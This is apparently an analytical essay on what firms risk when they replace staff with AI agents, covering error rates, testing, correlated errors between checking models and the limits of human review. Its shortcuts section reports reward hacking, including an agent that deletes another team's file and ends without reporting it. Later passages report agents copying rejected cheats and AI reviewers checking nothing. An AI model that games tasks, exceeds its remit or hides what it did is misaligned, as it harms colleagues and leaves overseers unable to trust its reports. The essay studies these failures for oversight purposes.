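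The 86% probably understates how reliable agents would be in an office. Kelly and colleagues at Google built the test from questions that at least one leading model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images. Agents that read typed orders should make fewer errors than the test found, though agents that read scanned invoices might not.

Small differences in error rates matter when a process has many steps, because the errors add up. If each of 20 steps goes right 97% of the time and nobody corrects anything along the way, the whole process goes right 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of the time. At 99.5% per step, it goes right about 90% of the time. Agents do notice some of their own mistakes, so a real process would do better.

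Inconsistency also makes agents harder to test. An ERP system with the same data and settings will process the same order the same way, so a team that has tested one kind of order knows how the system handles it. An agent that passes a test may still get the same case wrong the next time.

If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it handles *n* test cases without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. So after 300 tests without a mistake, a firm can be 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of such cases. At 10,000 orders a month, that could still mean nearly 100 wrong orders. The firm also has to repeat the tests when it changes models, which may be often. Evaluators were testing Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, Fable 5.1 in October and Fable 5.2 in November.

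Agents therefore avoid most of the rigidity that hurt Hershey, but a firm has to test them far more than it would test fixed rules. It can reduce that testing by having ordinary software process the expected cases identically every time and pass only the exceptions to an agent, which can apply some judgement that the old systems lacked.

### Learning from the best staff's conversations

The builders of expert systems in the 1980s had to persuade specialists to state their rules, but specialists cannot state rules for much of what they do. A language model learns from examples instead, so it can pick up a habit that the person who has it could not describe. This should help a firm keep some of the tacit knowledge that re-engineered companies lost.

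The best evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025). It covers 5,172 customer-support staff who solved technical problems by chat at a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages. It suggested replies, which staff could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats to favour patterns associated with quick solutions, especially in the chats of the best performers. Because staff received the assistant at different times, the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting, and each person with their own earlier record.

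With the assistant, staff solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced gained about 30%, while the best became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Employees with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. The weaker staff's messages also came to read more like the stronger staff's. When the assistant broke down, people who had been using it still worked faster than before they got it, so they had learned something from its suggestions.

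This is a better result than Xerox got from Eureka, its database of repair tips, and it required less of the experts, who did their normal work while the software learned from records of it.

But the assistant could learn only from what the chats contained, and technical support by chat is among the best-recorded jobs. Informal checks in hospitals leave little trace, so a model trained on patients' charts would learn the usual doses but have no examples of a nurse becoming suspicious.

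The record also goes out of date. The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which individual employees seldom saw but which appeared often enough in the company's chats for the software to learn from them. New problems have no past chats to learn from. Suppose that each year a fifth of the problems customers report are new kinds that replace older ones. After two years, 36% of the problems would be missing from a record made at the start, and after three years nearly half.

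While experts still work at the firm, they solve new problems and add the solutions to the record. If the firm has let them go, the new entries come from the agents themselves, and the firm has no expert solutions to check them against. Today's models reason far better than the GPT-3-based one in the study, and they can often work out a new technical fault from the manual. They are less likely to work out why the firm stopped trusting a certain supplier if the only person who knew never wrote it down.

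The assistant may have reduced what the experts added even while they were still employed, since the quality of their work declined slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt how top performers work. If the best people start accepting average suggestions, the next version of the software will have fewer good examples to learn from.

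Agents can preserve unwritten knowledge better than anything firms had in the 1990s, but only if a firm collects examples of its experts' work and lets those experts test the result before they leave. The study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues shows that a firm can spread what its experienced people know while it still employs them. It did not test what happens after they leave, so it does not show that a firm needs fewer of them, though it is sometimes read that way.

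### Software that takes days to replace

In the 1990s, firms were often stuck with a bad design because replacing it would take years. Canada still is, since it expects its Phoenix payroll system to keep paying some employees until the replacement is complete in 2031. AI has made the programming part of such projects much faster. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner, who created the programming tool Bun, described how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days.

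*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex newsletter, November 2026) describes a larger case. GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer did most of the work, with a team's support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two. By comparison, Hershey's ERP project cost more than $100 million, though that also covered much besides programming.

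A firm that can rebuild its software in months can correct a bad design before the damage accumulates. Agents can also reduce the staff needed to run old and new systems in parallel. Canada's government lacked the staff to run Phoenix alongside the old payroll system, but an agent could have entered every change in both and listed the paycheques that differed.

But Bun and the Copilot software already worked before they were rewritten, so their engineers could check the new code by comparing its behaviour with the old version's. A firm that has switched off its old process and found that the new one fails has no working version to copy. Many of Phoenix's problems also lay outside the code, in complicated pay rules and late paperwork, and rewriting the program in 11 days would not have fixed those.

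People take much longer to replace. A firm has to advertise, interview and train. In the customer-support study, new employees without the assistant needed more than six months to reach the level that others reached in two months with it. The assistant shortens the delay for knowledge that is already in the records, but it helps much less when a newcomer needs to know which colleague to phone or which customers always order the wrong part. The people who knew such things have usually found other jobs, and employers rehire few of the people they lay off.

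Improving the software does not undo all the damage. A customer who has moved to a competitor may not return, and an agent can delete something that nobody can restore. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects users' public reports of agents misbehaving. Of its 3,607 reports, 622 describe destructive actions, and its classifier rated 121 incidents of all kinds as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many uses of agents went well for each one, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

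Firms can now undo software changes much more easily than Hershey could, but staffing changes are as hard to undo as before. The new risk is that a manager who sees a program rewritten in two weeks may assume the whole redesign is equally reversible. It is safer to change the software as often as needed but keep the experienced staff until one version has lasted through the firm's busiest season.

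### Guesses and shortcuts

A clerk who does not know an answer will often say so, but leading AI models differ greatly in how often they do. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and reports the share of incorrectly answered or unanswered questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. In tests published in October and November 2026, the share was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

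The 59% leaves out every question the model got right, so it does not mean that most of the model's answers are wrong. In an invented example with 1,000 questions, one model knows 800 of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another knows only 700 but guesses on 4% of the rest.

| Outcome, out of 1,000 questions | Knows more, guesses often | Knows less, seldom guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 800 | 700 |
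| Wrong answer | 118 | 12 |
| Admits it does not know | 82 | 288 |

The first model scores higher on a test that counts only right answers. If every "don't know" goes to a person, the second model creates 206 more referrals than the first but 106 fewer wrong answers that could become escaped errors. The better choice for a firm depends on how much a wrong answer costs it and whether it still has enough people to handle the referrals. A firm that has planned its staffing around few referrals has an incentive to choose the model that guesses.

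Agents can also take shortcuts that satisfy the wording of their instructions but not the purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of test runs across 25 scenarios, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate was 62.8%, for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

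Cheating here includes both tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to finish the job. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared between teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then ended the task without filing a report. A person in the same office might have asked the other team first, and would probably have learned of the problem afterwards.

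The worst model's shortcut rate is nearly 80 times the best model's, and recent models have the lowest rates, so a firm can avoid most of this risk by choosing carefully. Even so, a rate of 0.8% would mean 80 shortcuts a month for a firm running 10,000 tasks, if its work resembled the test. Gray Swan's scenarios are a small sample, so a firm would have to measure the rate on its own tasks.

Employees guess and cut corners too, and the executives running Phoenix skipped some of its tests. But one employee's bad habit affects that person's work, and colleagues may notice it, while a firm that runs a thousand copies of one model has the same tendency in all of them. On guesses and shortcuts, agents are worse than 1990s software. An ERP system could apply the wrong rule thousands of times, but it did not invent a supplier's address or look for a way around the test.

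### Agents checking agents

Firms can have a second agent check the first one's work. The Center for AI Safety found that agents working on the freelance projects tended to overrate their own results. It added a critic, a separate agent that opened the files, took screenshots and compared them with the client's brief. The first agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out, and the results improved.

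The same researchers also tried to replace their human evaluators with an AI judge, which went badly. They set its standard so that it agreed with the humans about earlier models' work, and both accepted about 3% of those projects. Then they had it judge the work of two newer models.

| Model | Work that human evaluators accepted | Work that the AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
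| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work that the judge accepted. In one project, the client had asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude model and then produced an attractive picture with an image generator. Anybody who opened the 3D file could see that the two did not match, but the judge, like GPT-5.5, could not reliably operate 3D software, so it missed the mismatch.

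*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake, comparing hundreds of models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set and 60% on the other, at least about twice the rate the baselines predicted. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often than weaker ones did, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

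Later tests in specialised fields found even more agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not reliably pick it. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* examined agents applying company policies, which is closer to the work firms want to automate. When two models from different developers both failed a task, they made an identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells testing services, but its result fits the others and suggests that a checker from a second supplier will still miss many of the same errors.

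Human forecasters make mistakes that are much less alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by three models from different companies on 568 questions. The errors of each pair of models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. The usual figure for people is 0.1 to 0.3. If several forecasters are equally accurate, averaging *n* of them leaves a share

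(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

of one forecaster's squared error, where *r* is the correlation. Averaging three people with a correlation of 0.2 removes 53% of the error. Averaging the three models removes 15%. They were older models, and forecasting is harder than checking an invoice, but the calculation shows how much less a second opinion is worth when it comes from a similar source.

The effect on a checking process can be large. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, and a second agent does the same cases separately and flags every difference. The second agent is wrong on 10% of cases overall. If its errors were independent of the first agent's, it would be wrong on about ten of those 100 cases, so at most about ten mistakes would go unflagged. But suppose the cases are hard for both agents, and the second is wrong on half of them and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those, as in one of the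 multiple-choice sets. Then 30 mistakes would go unflagged, even though the second agent's overall error rate is still 10%.

These studies mostly concern misconceptions, where a model consistently gets something wrong. Kelly and colleagues also measured slips, where a model fails on one attempt and succeeds on another. In every family of questions, their five best models answered correctly on at least one of four attempts, so running the same model twice would often reveal a slip because the two answers would differ. A firm would still need another way to tell which answer is right. With a misconception, the second run will usually give the same wrong answer as the first.

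Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that saw a teammate cheat often copied it, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A firm that uses an agent to check work therefore also has to keep the rejected work where other agents cannot see it.

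The nurses' check was valuable because they could see the patient and the doctor's software could not. A checking agent that reads the same order, price list and policy as the first agent will tend to reach the same conclusion, whoever built it. One that compares the payment with the bank's records, or the shipment with a warehouse count, has information the first agent did not use. Fixed rules, such as refusing any payment above the value of the order, also help because they fail in different ways from a model. Agents can replace some of the checks that a redesign removes, but a firm that counts each extra agent as a fully independent check will overestimate its protection.

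### Savings promised in advance

Pacific Bell and Canada's government both decided how many jobs to cut before they knew how well the new process would work. Managers had promised savings by a certain date, and cutting staff was the part they could deliver on time. What the software could do had little to do with either decision.

Agents arguably make this mistake easier to avoid. Canada could not try Phoenix until IBM had built it, which took years. A firm can give an agent a sample of last month's cases this week, compare its answers with what the staff did, and set a savings target from the result. The agent's logs also record what it did in each case. Managers can therefore get better information than before, and get it earlier, about how many people a process needs.

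But managers do not always wait for evidence, or use it well when they have it. Block cut jobs based on a prediction about small teams, and Commonwealth Bank cut more jobs than its own call figures supported.

Rapid progress gives managers a new reason to cut staff early, since the next model may do what the current one cannot. On average, that expectation has been correct. Someone who saw the 2.5% score in October 2025 and expected agents to complete many more freelance projects soon was right within 13 months. Canada's officials had no comparable trend to support their forecast of 400 files per adviser.

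However, a firm cannot tell from the trend which of its own tasks agents will get better at. In July the Center for AI Safety analyzed the freelance projects and found that agents were no worse at jobs that had taken people a long time. Models finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A manager who cuts a department by 40% because agents can do 40% of such work may therefore keep people whose tasks the next model will take over and lose people the firm still needs.

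## Can the remaining staff check what agents produce?

A firm that keeps the right people still has to give them a job they can do. In most redesigns around agents, that job is reviewing. In BCG's example, an underwriter stops assessing every loan and instead audits the outcomes and looks at the exceptions. But people are often bad at finding errors in finished work, which is a different task from doing the work. The new arrangement may therefore be less safe than it looks on a process map, where a named person now has a duty to find the mistakes that colleagues used to notice by chance.

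### Noticing errors while doing the work

A clerk who prepares an invoice has to read the order, look up the customer and work out the total, so the clerk will probably notice if the quantity is ten times the usual one. A reviewer who gets the invoice from an agent receives it complete and neatly laid out. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to suspect one, guess where it might be and check the order. If the agent rarely makes mistakes, most of these checks find nothing, so the reviewer has less and less reason to make them.

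The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft, where computers had taken over routine control and operators had to watch them and step in when something went wrong. Operators who ran a plant by hand noticed odd readings on the instruments they were using, though they could easily miss changes on the others. But it was harder to notice problems just by watching. Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log did not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

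Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking a person to judge the computer's decisions. A firm automates a decision because the computer makes it better or faster than a person, so the person can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator also gets less practice, yet needs more skill than usual when the computer fails.

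Office reviewers have some advantages over those operators, because they can take their time checking an invoice and can open the original order. When they miss an error, it is usually because the output looks right. Psychologists call this automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it.

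The effect can be large even among specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions but still rated only 46% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right.

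Reviewers miss many errors even when they have no machine to defer to. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 reviewers of scientific work found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses helped only modestly.

### Thirty-six programmers and a silent defect

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how people miss an agent's errors. In the experiment, 36 people who could program in Python did six short tasks each. For each task, they asked a coding agent to write a function, reviewed the result and handed it over when they were satisfied. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that each person received two correct functions, two with a fault that an automated check flagged, and two with a silent defect that passed the check. The instructions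 warned everyone that the check covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 79% of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory check, but their extra checks were often too general to help. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance was not zero. In about half of the 71 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise the defect.

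People who noticed a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. That should worry a firm that plans to replace experienced staff with people who are good at directing agents, because knowledge of the work itself is what helped in this test.

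The overall catch rate of 39% does not apply to all review work. It ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and the agent's code was faulty two-thirds of the time, which no firm would tolerate. Such frequent errors give reviewers good reason to be suspicious, so they might catch a smaller share when errors are rare. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes, and people may check more carefully when their jobs depend on it.

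*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of the evidence about human review of AI is limited because it comes from artificial checking tasks. Evidence from real work can be more reassuring. In a randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments of their patients, and could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors did their own thinking, though it does not show whether they would have caught the chatbot's mistakes.

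Paying reviewers for accuracy may not help much. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Half could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small, but the result is still a caution for the company that considered giving its document reviewers gift cards, especially since the cards would have rewarded speed.

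The choice of reviewer seems to matter more. In the same experiment, people who were sceptical of AI found more errors than people who liked it, but also rejected more correct answers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as members of the public (3.9% compared with 9.0%). A firm that appoints its most enthusiastic AI users as reviewers may therefore be choosing the people least suited to the job.

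### More output than anyone can read

Even good reviewers can check only what they have time to read. The best figures on this come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, the October 2026 study in which agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

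Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains how the researchers calculated the six-to-one ratio. They counted only the interactive sessions that employees started themselves, added the hours of any helper agents working within those sessions, and assumed a 40-hour week for each employee. The ratio therefore measures how much activity people have to keep track of, not how much work the agents completed.

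Reading time varies widely between departments. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the hours each person would need to read one week of their agents' output. The last column shows how much of it a person could read in ten hours a week.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share covered in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 83% |
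| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 2% |

The researchers assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is slow enough to follow a text but too fast to check it against its sources, so they underestimated the time checking takes. However, much of what an agent writes is probably commentary and early drafts that nobody needs to check. The true burden depends on how much of the output needs checking, but for engineers it would be too large even if only a tenth did.

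Waiting for human input already took up 80% of the elapsed time in employees' sessions with Claude, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The agents are also poor at showing which requests matter. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for a bleeding finger. The share of sessions that employees spent managing agents instead of doing the work itself rose from 10% to 22%.

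Staff can also pass the checking on to one another. Huxiu reports that at some of the companies Anthropic interviewed, a few heavy users sent colleagues long AI-written documents, such as seven pages of instructions for the IT team. Such a document took seconds to produce but might take the recipient more than ten minutes to understand.

Suppose a team has 100 hours a month to review documents and each one takes 15 minutes, so it can review 400 a month. Over time, its agents produce more documents and become more accurate, but the team's reviewing time stays the same. Reviewers catch half of the errors in the documents they read.

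| Documents a month | Error rate | Share reviewed | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 100% | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 800 | 3% | 50% | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 20% | 40 | 4 | 36 |

In the last row the agents make half as many mistakes per document as in the first, but 36 mistakes a month reach customers instead of eight, and the firm has to correct them. The average customer is no worse off, because the share of documents that go out wrong falls slightly, from 2% to 1.8%. To keep the number at eight, the firm would need agents with an error rate of about 0.44%, a ninth of the original rate. Reviewers could read all 2,000 documents by spending three minutes on each, but the programmers who caught silent defects took longer than those who missed them.

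Anthropic's own figures do not show that errors have piled up. Park describes how the researchers compared agents' code with code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the software. Employees deleted or reversed both kinds equally often. This is an encouraging result for the quality of agents' code at a firm with unusually skilled reviewers. But people reverse code mainly when they notice a problem, so the comparison cannot reveal errors that nobody has found.

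### Skills that fade, and juniors who never learn them

Bainbridge warned that a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a machine may now be an inexperienced one. The best-known recent evidence comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, in which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in about 28% of patients before the AI was introduced and in about 22% after they had begun using it routinely.

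That is a fall of about a fifth within months, among experienced doctors. But the study was observational and compared two periods, so the patients may have differed between them. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The result is a reason to measure skills after introducing AI, but it cannot establish how quickly they fade.

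AI may interfere more with learning a skill than with keeping one. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the group that had used it averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs. The AI group finished slightly faster, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things scored much higher on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

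The study was small, and the quiz came straight after a single session. Its result also seems to conflict with the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which novices learned from an AI assistant and still worked faster when the assistant broke down. The difference may be that support staff read each suggestion, chose whether to send it and saw whether it solved the customer's problem, while someone who asks an agent for finished code can skip these steps.

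Some engineers at Anthropic already worry about losing the skills they need to write and criticise code, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. Juniors' share of the company's new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, and their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Because the company roughly tripled in size within a year, it may still employ more junior technical staff than before. Hiring managers now look mainly for judgement and the ability to work alone. Agents are good at the well-defined tasks that junior engineers usually get, but engineers have traditionally acquired judgement by doing those tasks.

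A firm that stops hiring juniors may not notice the effect for years. Suppose it has 60 experienced reviewers, loses 10% of them a year and replaces them with juniors who have trained for five years. If it stops hiring juniors today, those already in training will fill the gaps for the next five years. Five years after that, about 35 reviewers will be left. The firm could hire experienced people from its competitors, unless they have all stopped hiring juniors too. Agents have improved so fast that it is reasonable to hope they will need far fewer reviewers by then, but a firm that relies on this is making the same kind of bet as Canada's government made on Phoenix, over a longer period.

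A lawyer who has never written a particular kind of document may not be able to tell whether the AI's version is any good. The law firm that has juniors and seniors revise AI drafts together is trying to avoid this by letting juniors hear why a clause is wrong, much as Xerox's technicians learned from one another. Nobody has yet published a measure of how well the practice works. It also takes up the time of senior lawyers, who are in shortest supply at a firm with many agents.

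### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Showing staff more clearly what an agent did may not make their checks more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display with people who had to judge whether an agent had answered a question correctly. The display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and it helped participants find errors faster. But their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The test had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

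The evidence for automated tests is better, but only within the limits of what they cover. In the programming experiment, participants readily noticed a fault when a check failed and a message explained why. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automatic systems should "fail obviously" and that alarms should watch for rare events because people cannot. But people can mistake a passed test for proof. One participant saw the tests pass and assumed that the code was correct, although the instructions had said otherwise. Another noticed that the supplied example did not cover one of the requirements, tested that requirement and found the defect. A firm can encourage this kind of checking by listing next to each result what the test did not check.

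Firms can also give agents the tasks that take far less work to check than to do. In the emissions experiment, reviewers had the source table in front of them. They caught 82% of the wrong digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the accounting rules. A review of medical training, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, likewise reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Before handing over a task, firms therefore need to know how easily staff can check the work as well as how accurately the agent does it. A payment that staff can check against a bank statement is a better candidate for an agent than a supplier's risk rating, which a reviewer can check properly only by redoing the assessment.

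Planting known errors in reviewers' queues is a good way to measure how many errors they catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the errors, including 55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. With such figures for its own reviewers, a firm can decide whether review is worth its cost, although planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones.

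It is less certain that planted errors keep reviewers alert. In the programming experiment, participants caught half of the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Participants also fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though some of that improvement may have come from practice. Bainbridge thought faking computer failures would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system. A firm can reduce that risk by telling reviewers in advance that some errors are planted and revealing each one after they have dealt with it.

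Reviewers can catch more errors by concentrating on the riskiest cases. In the example with 2,000 documents, reviewers who pick 400 at random catch four of the 40 errors. If the firm can predict risk well enough that the riskiest 400 contain 24 of the errors, reviewers catch 12. But a firm that reviews only risky cases never learns whether the others are as safe as it thinks, so it also needs to check some of those at random. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies the rule for testing an agent to these checks. Under that rule, 300 clean results rule out a failure rate above about 1%, so a firm that can accept one wrong document in 200 needs about 600 clean checks for each kind of document before it stops reviewing that kind.

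The same paper shows how badly checking can fail when a firm overrates its agent. AI models acting as reviewers were told that 3% of the drafts were wrong, when the true rate was 30%. In 29 of 40 reviews, the reviewer looked up nothing, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the documents. When the reviewers were told the true rate, all of them looked something up and no wrong figure got through. Human reviewers may respond differently, so the case for risk-based sampling rests mainly on arithmetic.

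Having staff keep doing part of the work themselves is the oldest suggestion, but the evidence for it is still only indirect. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if managers dismissed that idea. The colonoscopy study suggests that skills decline without practice, but it did not test whether regular work without AI prevents the decline. If a document takes an hour to write, having staff write 5% of the 2,000 themselves would take 100 hours a month, as much as the whole review budget. Having them write 1% would take 20 hours and still give the firm a regular sample of human work to compare with what its agents produce.
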